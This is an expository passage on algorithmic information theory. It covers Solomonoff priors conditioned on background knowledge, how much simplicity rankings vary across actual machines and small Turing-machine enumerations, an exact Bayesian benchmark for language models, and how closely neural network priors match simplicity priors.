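If a learner already has some information, we can measure how much a program adds to it, rather than measuring the program from scratch. Hutter suggested this in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), where the machine can read background knowledge from an extra input tape. He also conceded that a Solomonoff prior's predictions can be arbitrary on data shorter than a typical interpreter. His remedy was to put all our scientific knowledge at the start of the data. The prior then has a long string to learn from, which should make the choice between reasonable machines matter less. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) describes this remedy as "a kind of grand transfer learning scheme", but still lists getting rid of the constants as future work.

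In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) build a general theory on the extra input tape. They favour programs that are short given all the information the learner already has, rather than programs that are simple in absolute terms.

### From simplicity to accessibility

Their argument starts from the fact that data alone can't justify preferring one kind of hypothesis. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range, and we have seen it map 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Both f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. For an input of 0, f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Past success with functions like f₁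 doesn't help, because extrapolating from earlier problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

A learner therefore needs some bias before it sees any data. Ebtekar and colleagues follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz in choosing a bias towards accessible methods, meaning those the learner could actually obtain. The learner should predict about as well as any of these methods, but it needn't match one that already contains next year's sports results.

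They measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it, and give four pointers to the text of *Hamlet*. At eight bits per character, the pointers have roughly these lengths.

| Pointer | What the reader needs | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Nothing else | 1,400,000 |
| A compressed file | A decompression program | 600,000 |
| A download command | A command line and internet access | 224 |
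| The words "Text of Hamlet" | The play in memory, or knowledge of where to find a copy | 112 |

The shorter pointers work only for readers who already have more data. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner has its information vantage point. Having more data doesn't always make a particular text more accessible. Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible 410-page book, but directions to any one of them would generally be as long as the book.

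### A machine with an oracle

Formally, the reference machine U has a second read-only tape, called an oracle, which holds the background information q. The new prior, M_U^q(x), is the probability that U's output begins with x when U runs random bits as a program that can read q. Similarly, K_U(x|q) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read q.

The earlier record of 1,000 coin flips needs a program of a little over 1,000 bits on an ordinary machine. If q contains the record, the program needs only the record's address and length and a command to copy it. Ebtekar and colleagues give a code that writes a number n in 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the record starts a trillion bits into q, the address takes 79 bits and the length takes 19. With a 20-bit copying command, the program is 118 bits long.

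Their main theorem compares this prior with any rival predictor, whose code we can call p. On any data x,

log loss of M_U^q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + a constant.

Here I(p : x | q) is the information p contains about x beyond what q provides. It equals the number of bits a learner with q would save in predicting x if it also had p.

The proof uses a fixed program that runs the contents of the oracle tape as a predictor. A learner with p on its tape therefore does at most a constant number of bits worse than the rival. Adding q to the tape increases the number of bits by at most another constant. So the rival's advantage over a learner that has only q is at most the number of bits saved by adding p, plus constants.

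If the rival contains 1,000 bits of the answers, it may do 1,000 bits better. A million random bits unrelated to the data would gain it almost nothing, although a bound based on the length of its code would allow an advantage of a million bits. A second theorem shows that a 50-bit program with access to q and a source of random bits can't produce rivals that contain, on average, more than about 50 bits of extra information about x.

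The main theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the data, but only for log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M_U^q guesses every bit wrong, while either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time. No program with access to q could generate the whole sequence, so we are unlikely to meet it.

### What happens to the interpreter constant

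Suppose machines U and V share a background that contains an interpreter for each machine that runs on the other. To run a V-program, U needs a short routine that fetches and starts the interpreter for V, followed by that interpreter's address. The interpreter constant is then the length of the routine plus the length of the address. An interpreter of 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, adds no more to the constant than one of 200 bits at the same address.

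The table shows the effect on the earlier example if the fetching routine takes 20 bits on each machine. In that example, the interpreters were 300 and 200 bits long, and only a lead of more than 500 bits was sure to survive a change of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues don't calculate such thresholds, so the numbers are inferred from their construction.

| Location of the interpreters | Constant in each direction | Lead needed to guarantee the ranking |
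|---|---|---|
| Not in the background | 300 and 200 | More than 500 |
| A trillion bits into the background | 99 | More than 198 |
| Entry 100 in a catalogue | 33 | More than 66 |
| Entry 3 in a catalogue | 23 | More than 46 |

The threshold falls by a factor of up to ten, but it is still higher than the law of nature's lead of 20 or 30 bits over the same law with a one-day exception.

The background also shortens the hypotheses, so their leads over one another shrink too. If h is itself entry 100 in the catalogue, a program can fetch it with about 33 bits, so no hypothesis can lead it by more than that. When the interpreters are at similar addresses, the ranking is guaranteed only if the lead is more than 66 bits. The smaller constant may therefore not secure the ranking of two hypotheses already in the background any better than before. Their order may well stay the same in practice, because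 both machines use the same addresses, but this would have to be checked for the particular pair.

Hutter's remedy of putting the background at the start of the data works differently, because the prior learns from it as from any other data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* illustrates the benefit with one image, which takes a million bits to describe, repeated endlessly. The usual bound allows about a million errors, but once the predictor has seen the image, its future errors are bounded by a small constant.

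Learning from the background makes predictions less dependent on the machine, but it leaves one hypothesis's lead over another unchanged if both gave the background the same probability. An oracle can change that lead because it changes the lengths of the programs, but its contents don't count as evidence about what comes next. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the probability of a 1 falls towards zero as a run of zeros in the data gets longer, but with the same zeros on the oracle tape, it never drops below a fixed positive value that depends on U.

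### When looking things up takes time

All these results assume unlimited computing time, and time limits change the conclusions considerably. Ebtekar and colleagues call the trade-off between time and data "beyond our scope", and remark that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

Storing an interpreter makes it cheaper to specify but no faster to run. If it slows programs down by a factor of a and fetching it takes negligible time, then

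Kt_U(x|q) ≤ Kt_V(x|q) + length of routine and address + log₂ a.

With a 300-bit interpreter and a thousandfold slowdown, the total constant was 310 bits. Moving the interpreter to entry 100 reduces the constant to 43 bits, 10 of which come from the slowdown. If the overhead is quadratic, the time penalty still grows by 40 bits for the earlier hypothesis g, which takes 2^40 steps, and by 15 bits for h, which takes 2^15. Once the interpreters are in the background, running time can easily become the larger source of machine dependence.

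Two machines with the same background can rank g and h differently, because fetching from the background may take time too. On the original machine, g had 100 bits and a Levin cost of 140, and h had 120 bits and a Levin cost of 135. Suppose both now need an interpreter stored a trillion bits, or about 2^40, into the background. The address and any slowdown add the same amount to both Levin costs, so they can be ignored here. A machine that can jump to any address fetches the interpreter almost at once, so h keeps its lead of 5 bits. A machine that has to wind through a tape takes about 2^40 steps to reach it. This doubles g's running time, which adds 1 bit to its Levin cost, but it raises h's running time from 2^15 steps to about 2^40, which adds 25 bits. The Levin costs become 141 and 160, so g leads by 19 bits.

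The main theorem also fails for a learner with limited time. Suppose the background contains the earlier 500-bit program, which uses a pseudorandom generator to print a million bits in 2^24 steps. With unlimited time, the learner can predict the whole string and lose only the few bits needed to point to the program. With only 2^20 steps, it can generate about 62,500 bits, and without a faster method it loses about one bit on each of the other 937,500. A rival that has the finished string in its code loses nothing. The rival contains almost no extra information in the theorem's sense, because the string follows from the background, but its total loss is more than 900,000 bits lower.

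This means that a time-bounded learner's background has to include the results of past computations as well as the facts and programs behind them. Adding a table of results that a stored program could generate can change a ranking when there is a time penalty, but makes almost no difference without one. If g uses its 2^40 steps on a search whose result is entry 100 in the catalogue, it can look up the result instead. The lookup adds 13 bits for the address but cuts the running time to 2^10 steps, so g's Levin cost falls to 123, 12 bits below h's.

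Background information can also save much computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues note that running all programs in parallel can approximate their prior, with an overhead that grows exponentially with the length of the predictor being matched. If a good predictor takes 300 bits from scratch but 40 bits given the background, the overhead factor falls from 2^300 to 2^40, about a trillion. That is still large, so they advise only that general-purpose AI systems can aim for the theorem's bound when they have far more computing power than the rival predictor needs.

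### Whether the background only relocates the choice

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a finite background can be built into the machine. For any universal machine U and any finite background q, another universal machine behaves exactly as U does with access to q. Their method is then ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine, so choosing a background is formally the same as choosing a machine.

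They add a reason for choosing it. In comments on the forum LessWrong before the paper appeared, Ebtekar argued that a learner should use the machine it already has. A machine with knowledge of the future built in would predict better, but nobody can obtain one without first seeing the data. This is a good answer to proposals for a machine with tomorrow's coin flips built in. It is less helpful when two machines differ only in which of two equally successful hypotheses they favour, because neither machine contains extra information about the data.

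We must also choose the machine U that reads the background. Ebtekar and colleagues want it to be a "Schelling point", a choice that people would settle on because each expects the others to make it. They suggest a machine that is easy to build from physical processes and on which the few special programs in their proofs are short. Each person's own languages and tools can then go into that person's background. If several machines are common knowledge, they can all go at the front of the background, where each has a short address.

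Requiring those special programs to be short rules out very awkward machines, such as one that ignores every program under 1,000 bits. But it barely counts against the contrived machine with a built-in record of coin flips, where each special program is only one bit longer. People would no doubt agree to reject that machine, but their agreement would depend on a shared sense of what is natural, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

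The order of the background information also matters. Moving an item from position one trillion to position 1,000 shortens its address from 79 bits to 19, which multiplies its prior weight by 2^60, or about 10^18. Ebtekar and colleagues touch on this when they say the Library of Babel would be useful if it displayed *Hamlet* on an altar. Two learners with the same information may therefore rank hypotheses differently because they store that information in different orders.

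Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) gives a case that tests the proposal. After a run of zeros, more zeros are simpler than ones on a "natural" machine, while ones are simpler on a "gruesome" machine. Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that our computers and textbooks are natural. That explains why we predict zeros, but a learner with only gruesome equipment could defend predicting ones in the same way. Ebtekar expects universes with laws like ours to produce minds with similar built-in priors, so such a learner may never arise. But that would be a fact about physics and evolution, which the theorem doesn't establish.

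Muhlstein (2020) had already argued in *The Relativity of Induction* that all learning depends on an initial guess, and Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a preferred machine are really arguments for particular inductive biases. Ebtekar and colleagues largely accept this. Their proposal is a real improvement for a learner deciding what to believe, because it replaces an arbitrary choice with a mostly factual question about what the learner already has. To predict which hypothesis another learner will favour, such as which goal an AI system will acquire given its model of the world, someone would need to know what that learner has stored, how it is arranged and how quickly the learner can use it.

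## How much simplicity rankings differ between actual machines

The earlier examples used made-up interpreter lengths of 200 and 300 bits. Real interpreters exist for some very small languages, so we can check how realistic those numbers are. For very short strings, researchers have also run every small machine of a given type and compared which strings are simple on different types.

### Interpreters in a few hundred bits

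Lambda calculus is a formal language in which every program is a function applied to other functions. The computer scientist John Tromp designed a version that writes programs in bits, so their lengths are easy to measure. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) uses this version to give numerical values for several constants that the theory usually leaves unspecified. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* also gives interpreters for a byte-based version of the language and for Brainfuck, a tiny language whose eight commands move along a tape and change its cells. The programmer Justine (2022) published a 383-byte interpreter for lambda calculus that people could attach to the front of a compressed file to make it unpack itself on an ordinary computer.

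| Interpreter written in | Runs programs in | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 232 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Byte-based lambda calculus | 355 |
| Byte-based lambda calculus | Brainfuck | 829 |
| An ordinary computer's machine code | Binary lambda calculus | 3,064 |

The 232 bits in the first row show how short a complete interpreter can be, but they are not a constant between two machines, because no machine needs an interpreter for its own programs. The other lengths are roughly in line with Kolmogorov's guess of hundreds of bits.

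For objects of tens or hundreds of bits, these constants are too large for the invariance theorem to guarantee that any ranking holds on both machines, since a lead has to exceed the two interpreter lengths combined. Tromp leaves writing the lambda calculus interpreter in Brainfuck as an exercise. Even if it took no bits, the lead would have to exceed 829 bits, unless somebody finds a shorter Brainfuck interpreter. A hypothesis with a 500-bit program can't trail another by more than 500 bits, so the theorem can't guarantee that it stays behind on the other machine.

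Switching machines can change the program length for a particular object by much less than the length of an interpreter. Tromp has a 167-bit program in binary lambda calculus that generates the prime numbers. A Haskell program for the primes is 23 bytes long, or 184 bits. That is only 17 bits more, although an interpreter for all of Haskell, including its large library, would be very long. The gap is wider for some other objects. A 55-bit program in binary lambda calculus prints 65,536 ones, while the compression formats gzip and bzip2 need 344 and 352 bits for the same output.

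Even the length of a single program can depend on how its commands are encoded. Three bits are enough to specify one of Brainfuck's eight commands, but Tromp's interpreter reads each command as an eight-bit character. A program of 100 commands is therefore 300 bits long in the first encoding and 800 bits long in the second.

### Running every small machine

Searching for a string's shortest program is hard, but we can instead estimate its complexity from how often random programs produce it. By Levin's coding theorem, if we restrict the Solomonoff prior to programs that print exactly x and halt, minus the base-2 logarithm of their total probability equals K(x), up to a constant. A string that random programs often produce must therefore have a short program.

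Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and their co-authors estimate a string's complexity by running every Turing machine of a given size on a blank tape and counting how often each string comes out. If one in 1,024 of the machines that halt produces a string, its estimated complexity is 10 bits.

*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments. The experiment covers all 22^10 (about 26.6 trillion) machines with five states and two tape symbols. Because of symmetries, only about 9.7 trillion of them had to be run. The outputs include every string shorter than 12 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

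Soler-Toscano and colleagues had to choose how long to run each machine. Any four-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, so stopping there misses no halting machines. The longest halting run of a five-state machine is 47,176,870 steps, though this was only conjectured at the time. They stopped every five-state machine after 500 steps, a little under five times the four-state maximum.

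*Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (Zenil, Badillo and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of such limits on the 11 billion four-state machines. The limit affected how many of the 8,190 strings of 1 to 12 bits appeared.

| Step limit | Strings produced |
|---|---|
| 27 | 847 |
| 54 | 1,225 |
| 81 | 1,286 |
| 107 (no machine halts later) | 1,302 |

A limit of 27 steps excludes about a third of the strings that four-state machines can produce. The missing strings tend to be the most complex, so a tight limit affects the bottom of the ranking much more than the top. The five-state machines produced all but two of the 8,190 strings.

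### How well different machines agree

In *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, Delahaye and Zenil (2008) hoped to use such counts to identify natural machines. They proposed looking for types of machine that produce similar output frequencies without having been designed to, and defining complexity relative to those machines.

Delahaye and Zenil compared 4,096 two-state Turing machines with 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours. After 30 steps, 000 and 111 together made up about 87 per cent of the Turing machines' three-bit outputs, and they were also the most common outputs of the automata. The order of some other strings differed. When Delahaye and Zenil grouped strings that are reversals or complements of each other, such as 001, 100, 110 and 011, the two rankings matched. However, this grouping leaves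 only three classes of three-bit strings, so two random rankings would match one time in six.

Later experiments added other types of machine. *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009) included Post tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from one end of a string and add symbols to the other. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) reported stable results with Turing machines that move around a grid instead of along a tape.

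Zenil, Badillo and colleagues also tested weaker models, including finite-state transducers, which read an input once and have no tape for storage. They concluded that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60 per cent of the bias towards simple strings even in these models. The transducers' rank correlation with Turing machines stayed below 0.9 on Kendall's measure, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under one scoring method, the transducers assigned only 12 different complexity values, so they could not distinguish most strings from one another.

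Time-limited Turing machines can reach a correlation of 1 with the full four-state set when the limit is 107 steps, but only because the two sets are then the same machines. The ranking after 107 steps agreed less well with the five-state ranking than the ranking after 27 steps did. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues explain that the strings produced within 27 steps are the most frequent ones, whose ranks settle first. Strong agreement on a short list of very simple strings is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the rest. Machines that never halt, such as cellular automata, remained closer to Turing machines with low step limits even when given more states.

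Ozelim and Zenil (2026) make a broader comparison in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They built a machine called F, a relative of Brainfuck with five instructions: move left, move right, flip the current bit, begin a loop and end a loop. Over all strings of up to 12 bits, description lengths on F had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.71 with published values from small Turing machines. F's tape starts full of zeros, so printing a zero takes fewer instructions than printing a one, and the first bit of its output is a 1 only 28 per cent of the time. When they added one bit to each program to choose whether to swap zeros and ones, the correlation rose to between 0.84 and 0.86.

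If the two machines' values roughly followed a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 would mean that the machines rank about one in six pairs of strings in opposite orders, and a correlation of 0.68 would mean about one in four. Part of the correlation comes from length alone, since longer strings tend to be more complex on every machine, so agreement among strings of the same length may be weaker.

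The machines in these experiments are also more alike than they may seem. Nearly all have a few rules, two symbols and a blank starting state, and none has a library. The same researchers made most of the comparisons. Averaging over reversals and complements also removes some disagreements before anyone measures the ranks. Zenil, Badillo and colleagues list sensitivity to the choice of enumeration as an open question.

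Small conventions matter even within one type of machine. *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods* (2026) applies the method to the Phaistos Disc, using 16,777,216 three-state machines, each run for at most 21 steps. Soler-Toscano and colleagues' rules would give only 7,529,536 machines with three states and two symbols. The Phaistos study warns that its values differ from those in larger databases and can be reproduced only with its conventions for transitions and halting.

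### A benchmark with an exact answer

Ozelim and Zenil built F for a language-model benchmark released in August 2026. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and ran each for at most 1,024 steps on a tape of 128 cells. A program of L instructions counts as (L + 1) · log₂ 6 bits long, rounded up, so the longest programs are 37 bits. They computed the weights from these lengths, as in the Solomonoff prior.

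With so few programs, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. In an induction task, a language model is given several inputs to a hidden program with their outputs, and must predict the output for a new input. To find the exact answer, the computer discards every program that contradicts the examples and adds up the weights of the rest. In a continuation task, the model predicts an output one symbol at a time, including where it ends. Here the prior also penalises running time, much as S_Kt does but more steeply. The penalty for a program that takes 1,024 steps is 17 bits, compared with 10 under S_Kt.

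The score is 1 for a model whose probabilities match the exact ones, 0.5 for random keystrokes and 0 for the worst possible predictions. Ozelim and Zenil could obtain probabilities from 81 runs of 46 models, and 78 of these runs scored below 0.5. Yet models in the wider test answered up to 92 per cent of the induction questions correctly. A low score does not show that a model reasons badly. The prompts contain no reference to F or its prior, so a model could update its beliefs perfectly from a different prior and still score poorly.

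They then repeated the induction tasks with a different prior, using programs of up to 13 instructions with no time penalty. The main test had used programs of up to six instructions with a time penalty. The most probable answer stayed the same in 98 per cent of cases, and the language models kept almost the same order (rank correlation 0.975). The number of runs below 0.5 fell from 80 to 76 of 81 on induction alone and stayed at 77 of 80 on the combined score.

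The exact probabilities moved by an average of only 0.028 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. On these tasks, changing how running time is weighted accounted for about 0.027 bits of this, more than ten times the roughly 0.002 bits from doubling the maximum program length.

The order of the models was less robust to a change in what the score measures. On continuation tasks, 89 per cent of the models' distance from the exact probabilities came from predicting where the output ends. When Ozelim and Zenil scored only the zeros and ones, 69 of 80 runs were still worse than random keystrokes, but the new order of the models correlated at 0.18 with the old one.

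All these checks used F as the reference machine. Ozelim and Zenil say that the absolute distances, the scores and most of the model rankings are relative to F and could change on another machine. Their longest program is 37 bits long, and they write that the invariance theorem "provides no protection at this scale". For comparison, Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck is 22 times as long as that program. Ozelim and Zenil have not calculated the exact answers on a second type of machine. They note that renaming F's instructions would not count as a test, because every program would keep its length.

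Some of their findings don't use F's probabilities. One is that further examples led the models to lose a correct answer 6,545 times and to gain one 13,702 times. Another uses the usual limit on total log loss. A Bayesian predictor with a prior over deterministic programs can lose at most the number of bits by which that prior penalises the true program. In 86.7 per cent of the recorded sequences, the models had already lost more than 10 bits, and in 39.3 per cent more than 20. But a prior on some other machine could easily penalise the true program by 200 bits, and losses this small, on sequences of at most nine symbols, can't rule out such a prior.

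### From short strings to larger objects

Enumeration can't go much further than it has. There are about 3,600 times as many six-state machines as five-state ones, and Soler-Toscano and colleagues expect exponential growth in computing power to increase the length of the strings it can cover only linearly, so strings of several hundred bits are out of reach.

*A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for longer objects. The method cuts the object into small blocks, looks up the complexity of each distinct block in the small-machine tables, adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of times the block occurs, and sums the results. The paper found that when the method loses accuracy, it performs like Shannon entropy, which measures only how unevenly symbols or blocks occur.

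Shuffling the blocks leaves this sum unchanged, even if it destroys the pattern that made the object simple. The earlier million-bit pseudorandom string has a 500-bit program, but its blocks occur about as often as they would in coin flips, so the method would give it nearly the same complexity as a random string of the same length. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021), which used 12-bit blocks to look for simple plans, notes that a method able to detect global patterns might have favoured different plans. In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues apply a version to networks with up to a billion weights, using blocks of at most four by four bits, and warn that such tables can miss structure at larger scales. If two machines agree on the complexity of every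 small block, their block-based estimates for the whole object will also agree, but its true complexity may still differ between them.

Agreement on 12-bit strings is also weak evidence that machines agree on larger objects, where built-in operations matter more. Printing 12 zeros doesn't require a library in any language, but a program of several hundred bits may well use one. None of the comparisons between machine types applied the same time penalty to both machines and checked whether the rankings still agreed.

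The measurements therefore support confidence in the rankings at two extremes. Highly repetitive strings come out as simple on small machines of quite different designs. For very large differences, such as a million zeros against a million coin flips, the invariance theorem settles the order when time is unlimited, because the interpreters are only a few thousand bits long. Most arguments about hypotheses fall between these extremes. The plain law of nature was simpler than the law with a one-day exception by 20 or 30 bits, and neither the enumerations nor the measured interpreters can show that a difference of that size holds across machines. Someone who wants to rely on it would have to write both hypotheses in several languages and compare the lengths, and the running times too if the prior counts them.

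## How close a neural network's prior is to a time-bounded simplicity prior

A neural network does a long series of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit the data. The weights take the place of the program, and the architecture, which determines what the network does with its weights, takes the place of the reference machine. The Solomonoff prior is defined by running the reference machine on random bits. We can similarly define a network prior P(f) as the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f.

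This makes the choice of machine more concrete, but doesn't remove it. Engineers choose the number of layers, the function each neuron applies to its input, and the spread of the initial weights, and any of these choices can change P(f). The training algorithm may also reach some solutions more easily than others for reasons unrelated to P(f).

### What counts as running time in a network

In a fixed-depth network, every input passes through the same number of layers, which sets a hard time limit. A network with 100 layers can't carry out 2^40 steps one after another, so it can compute the result only if there is a shortcut or the weights already store the answers. Each layer also has its own weights, so a longer computation needs a larger network.

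A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly until one of its outputs signals a stop. Ten passes and 2^40 passes use the same weights, so a short description can produce a long computation, as it can with an ordinary program.

A language model that writes out its reasoning also works in a loop. Each symbol it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so its running time grows with the length of the text. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) reviews proofs that both kinds of loop let a transformer compute anything a Turing machine can, given enough memory. Networks of bounded depth can't compute everything a Turing machine can.

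None of these designs imposes a one-bit penalty for each doubling of running time, as Levin complexity does. A network without a loop needs extra weights to run extra steps, and it can't run any steps beyond its last layer. If the network has a loop, it can run extra steps without penalty until someone stops it. Hard time limits and circuit size therefore model networks better than S_Kt or S_Fast does.

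### Measuring the prior on small functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) estimated a network's prior over Boolean functions of seven bits. Each function assigns one output bit to each of 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They took a network with 10 layers of 40 neurons each, drew its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded which function it computed each time.

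A function's complexity was measured by applying a Lempel–Ziv method, related to the one used in zip files, to the function's list of outputs. The method gives low values to lists that repeat earlier patterns. This measure doesn't depend on the network, which matters because, as Sterkenburg argues, any predictor favours what is simple in its own code.

When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability P(f) that the random network produced a function f fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is the function's Lempel–Ziv complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which cancels this fall, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. A function picked uniformly from all 2^128 would almost always have close to the maximum complexity.

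Mingard and colleagues then raised the standard deviation in steps to 8, and the bias towards simple functions weakened. Their neurons used the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With large weights, such a network becomes chaotic: small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) describes the pattern as an upper limit on P(f) proportional to 2^−aK, where a is 1 in the orderly regime and less than 1 in the chaotic one.

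A small change in a has a large effect. If a is 0.8 and P(f) is close to its limit, the functions of complexity K have a total weight proportional to 2^K · 2^−0.8K = 2^0.2K. Functions of complexity 100 then have 1,024 times the total weight of functions of complexity 50. If a were 1, the two groups would have equal weight. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network almost always produced one.

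The difference remained after training. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half the test inputs wrong on average. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a standard deviation of 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also increased the errors of networks trained on two standard image datasets.

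Multiplying the network prior by the likelihood of the data, as in Bayes' rule, predicted the main trends in the trained networks' results. The architecture and initial weights therefore explained most of the inductive bias in these experiments. This may not be true of large language models, where Mingard and colleagues expect the training algorithm to add important biases.

### What the measurements leave open

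Changing the spread of the initial weights is a change of reference machine that multiplies the exponent by a, rather than just shifting complexities by up to a constant, as in the invariance theorem. When a falls from 1 to 0.8, a lead of 50 bits shrinks to 40, and a lead of 500 bits shrinks to 400. The prior's sensitivity to the spread depends on the type of neuron. With ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, the spread made almost no difference.

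The limit 2^−aK also doesn't guarantee that every simple function is likely. One example is parity on seven inputs, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A very short program can print its list of outputs, which is the start of the Thue–Morse sequence. Mingard's thesis studies a simplified network that corresponds exactly to formulas built as an OR of several ANDs, such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃)". A function's shortest such formula determines how large the network's weights must be, and the network's prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas. For parity, every AND must mention all seven inputs, because changing any one of them changes the answer. The formula therefore needs 64 ANDs, the most any seven-input function can require.

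A looped network that reads one bit at a time can compute parity by storing a single bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. Parity is therefore among the simplest functions for this architecture, even though it is among the most complex for another.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that adding ReLU layers to infinitely wide networks strengthens their bias towards functions that return the same answer for nearly all inputs. This bias differs from a preference for short programs, because a function that copies its first input is very simple but returns 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half.

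Mingard's thesis also reports that priors across architectures follow Zipf's law. If we rank functions from most to least likely, the probability of each is inversely proportional to its rank. This describes only the shape of the prior, so two architectures could both follow Zipf's law exactly while ranking the functions in opposite orders.

### Converting between networks and bounded machines

Experiments on 128 inputs can't show how close a large network is to a universal machine with limited time. Bushnaq's error bound for such machines allowed a change of machine when there was time to spare, and Bushnaq derived a similar bound for networks. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a limited region of possible weights. Suppose a fraction 2^−C of that region gives predictions within ε bits per label of some good predictor's. Then after n labels, the learner's total loss is at most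 C + εn bits more than that predictor's.

C is the analogue of program length. A smaller ε reduces the second term, but less of the region then qualifies, which increases C.

Bushnaq made two conjectures about converting between these priors:

1. A learner that uses a bounded universal machine can match any function in a network. The extra loss is at most the function's C on the network plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, as long as the machine has enough time and memory.
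2. A learner that uses a network can match any program on a bounded machine. The extra loss is at most the program's length plus the cost of describing that machine within the network.

If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with a network would be little more than a change of programming language. Bushnaq thinks something like the first conjecture is true, because a universal machine can simulate any network to whatever precision we need.

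Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a version without time limits for sequences of outcomes. They build a program that chooses random weights gradually, narrowing a large region of possible values as it produces more data. At outcome t, the remaining imprecision changes the log loss by at most 1/t² nats. These errors add up to at most π²/6 nats, or about 2.4 bits, however long the data are. The Solomonoff prior's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the network's Bayesian average by at most the length of the program plus about 2.4 bits. The proof requires the probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights and never to fall below some positive level.

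Bushnaq doubts that the second conjecture holds for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any set of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doesn't expect a uniform prior over polynomials to behave like a prior over programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a bounded universal machine, such as transformers that write out their reasoning. He first thought this ability would be enough, but had trouble proving it.

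Unused weights are the obstacle to a close match between the two priors. A program's unused bits can take any value, but a network's unused weights are still connected to the rest of the network and may spoil the computation unless they stay close to zero. If a million unused weights each have to avoid just 1 per cent of their range, the chance that all of them do so is 0.99^1,000,000, which is equivalent to adding about 14,500 bits to the program's length.

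Bushnaq's attempted proofs kept producing a factor that multiplies the program's length. With a factor of 3, a 400-bit program could take up to 1,200 bits on the network, while a 650-bit program might still take about 650. The shorter program could therefore lose its 250-bit advantage even if the two descriptions of the machines took no bits.

### Small weights and short programs in looped networks

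Another approach is to ask how large the weights have to be. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. Musat studied looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum. He measured their size by the weight norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to some power p of at least 1. He proved that

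(smallest weight norm of a network that computes f) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. If every non-zero weight is either δ or −δ, the left-hand side is simply the number of non-zero weights.

One direction of the proof turns a network into a program. Musat first removes every neuron that has no incoming non-zero weights, so a network with N non-zero weights has at most about N neurons. The program lists the position of each weight, using about log₂ N bits for each, along with the weights' values and a fixed routine that runs the network. K(f) is therefore at most N log₂ N bits plus a constant multiple of N.

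Musat turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero entries in a large table of weights. These entries can be arranged in so many ways that each can carry nearly log₂ K bits, although its value carries almost none. A few other weights read the table one entry at a time and write out the program. The rest of the network simulates a universal machine, using the transformer's growing input as the tape.

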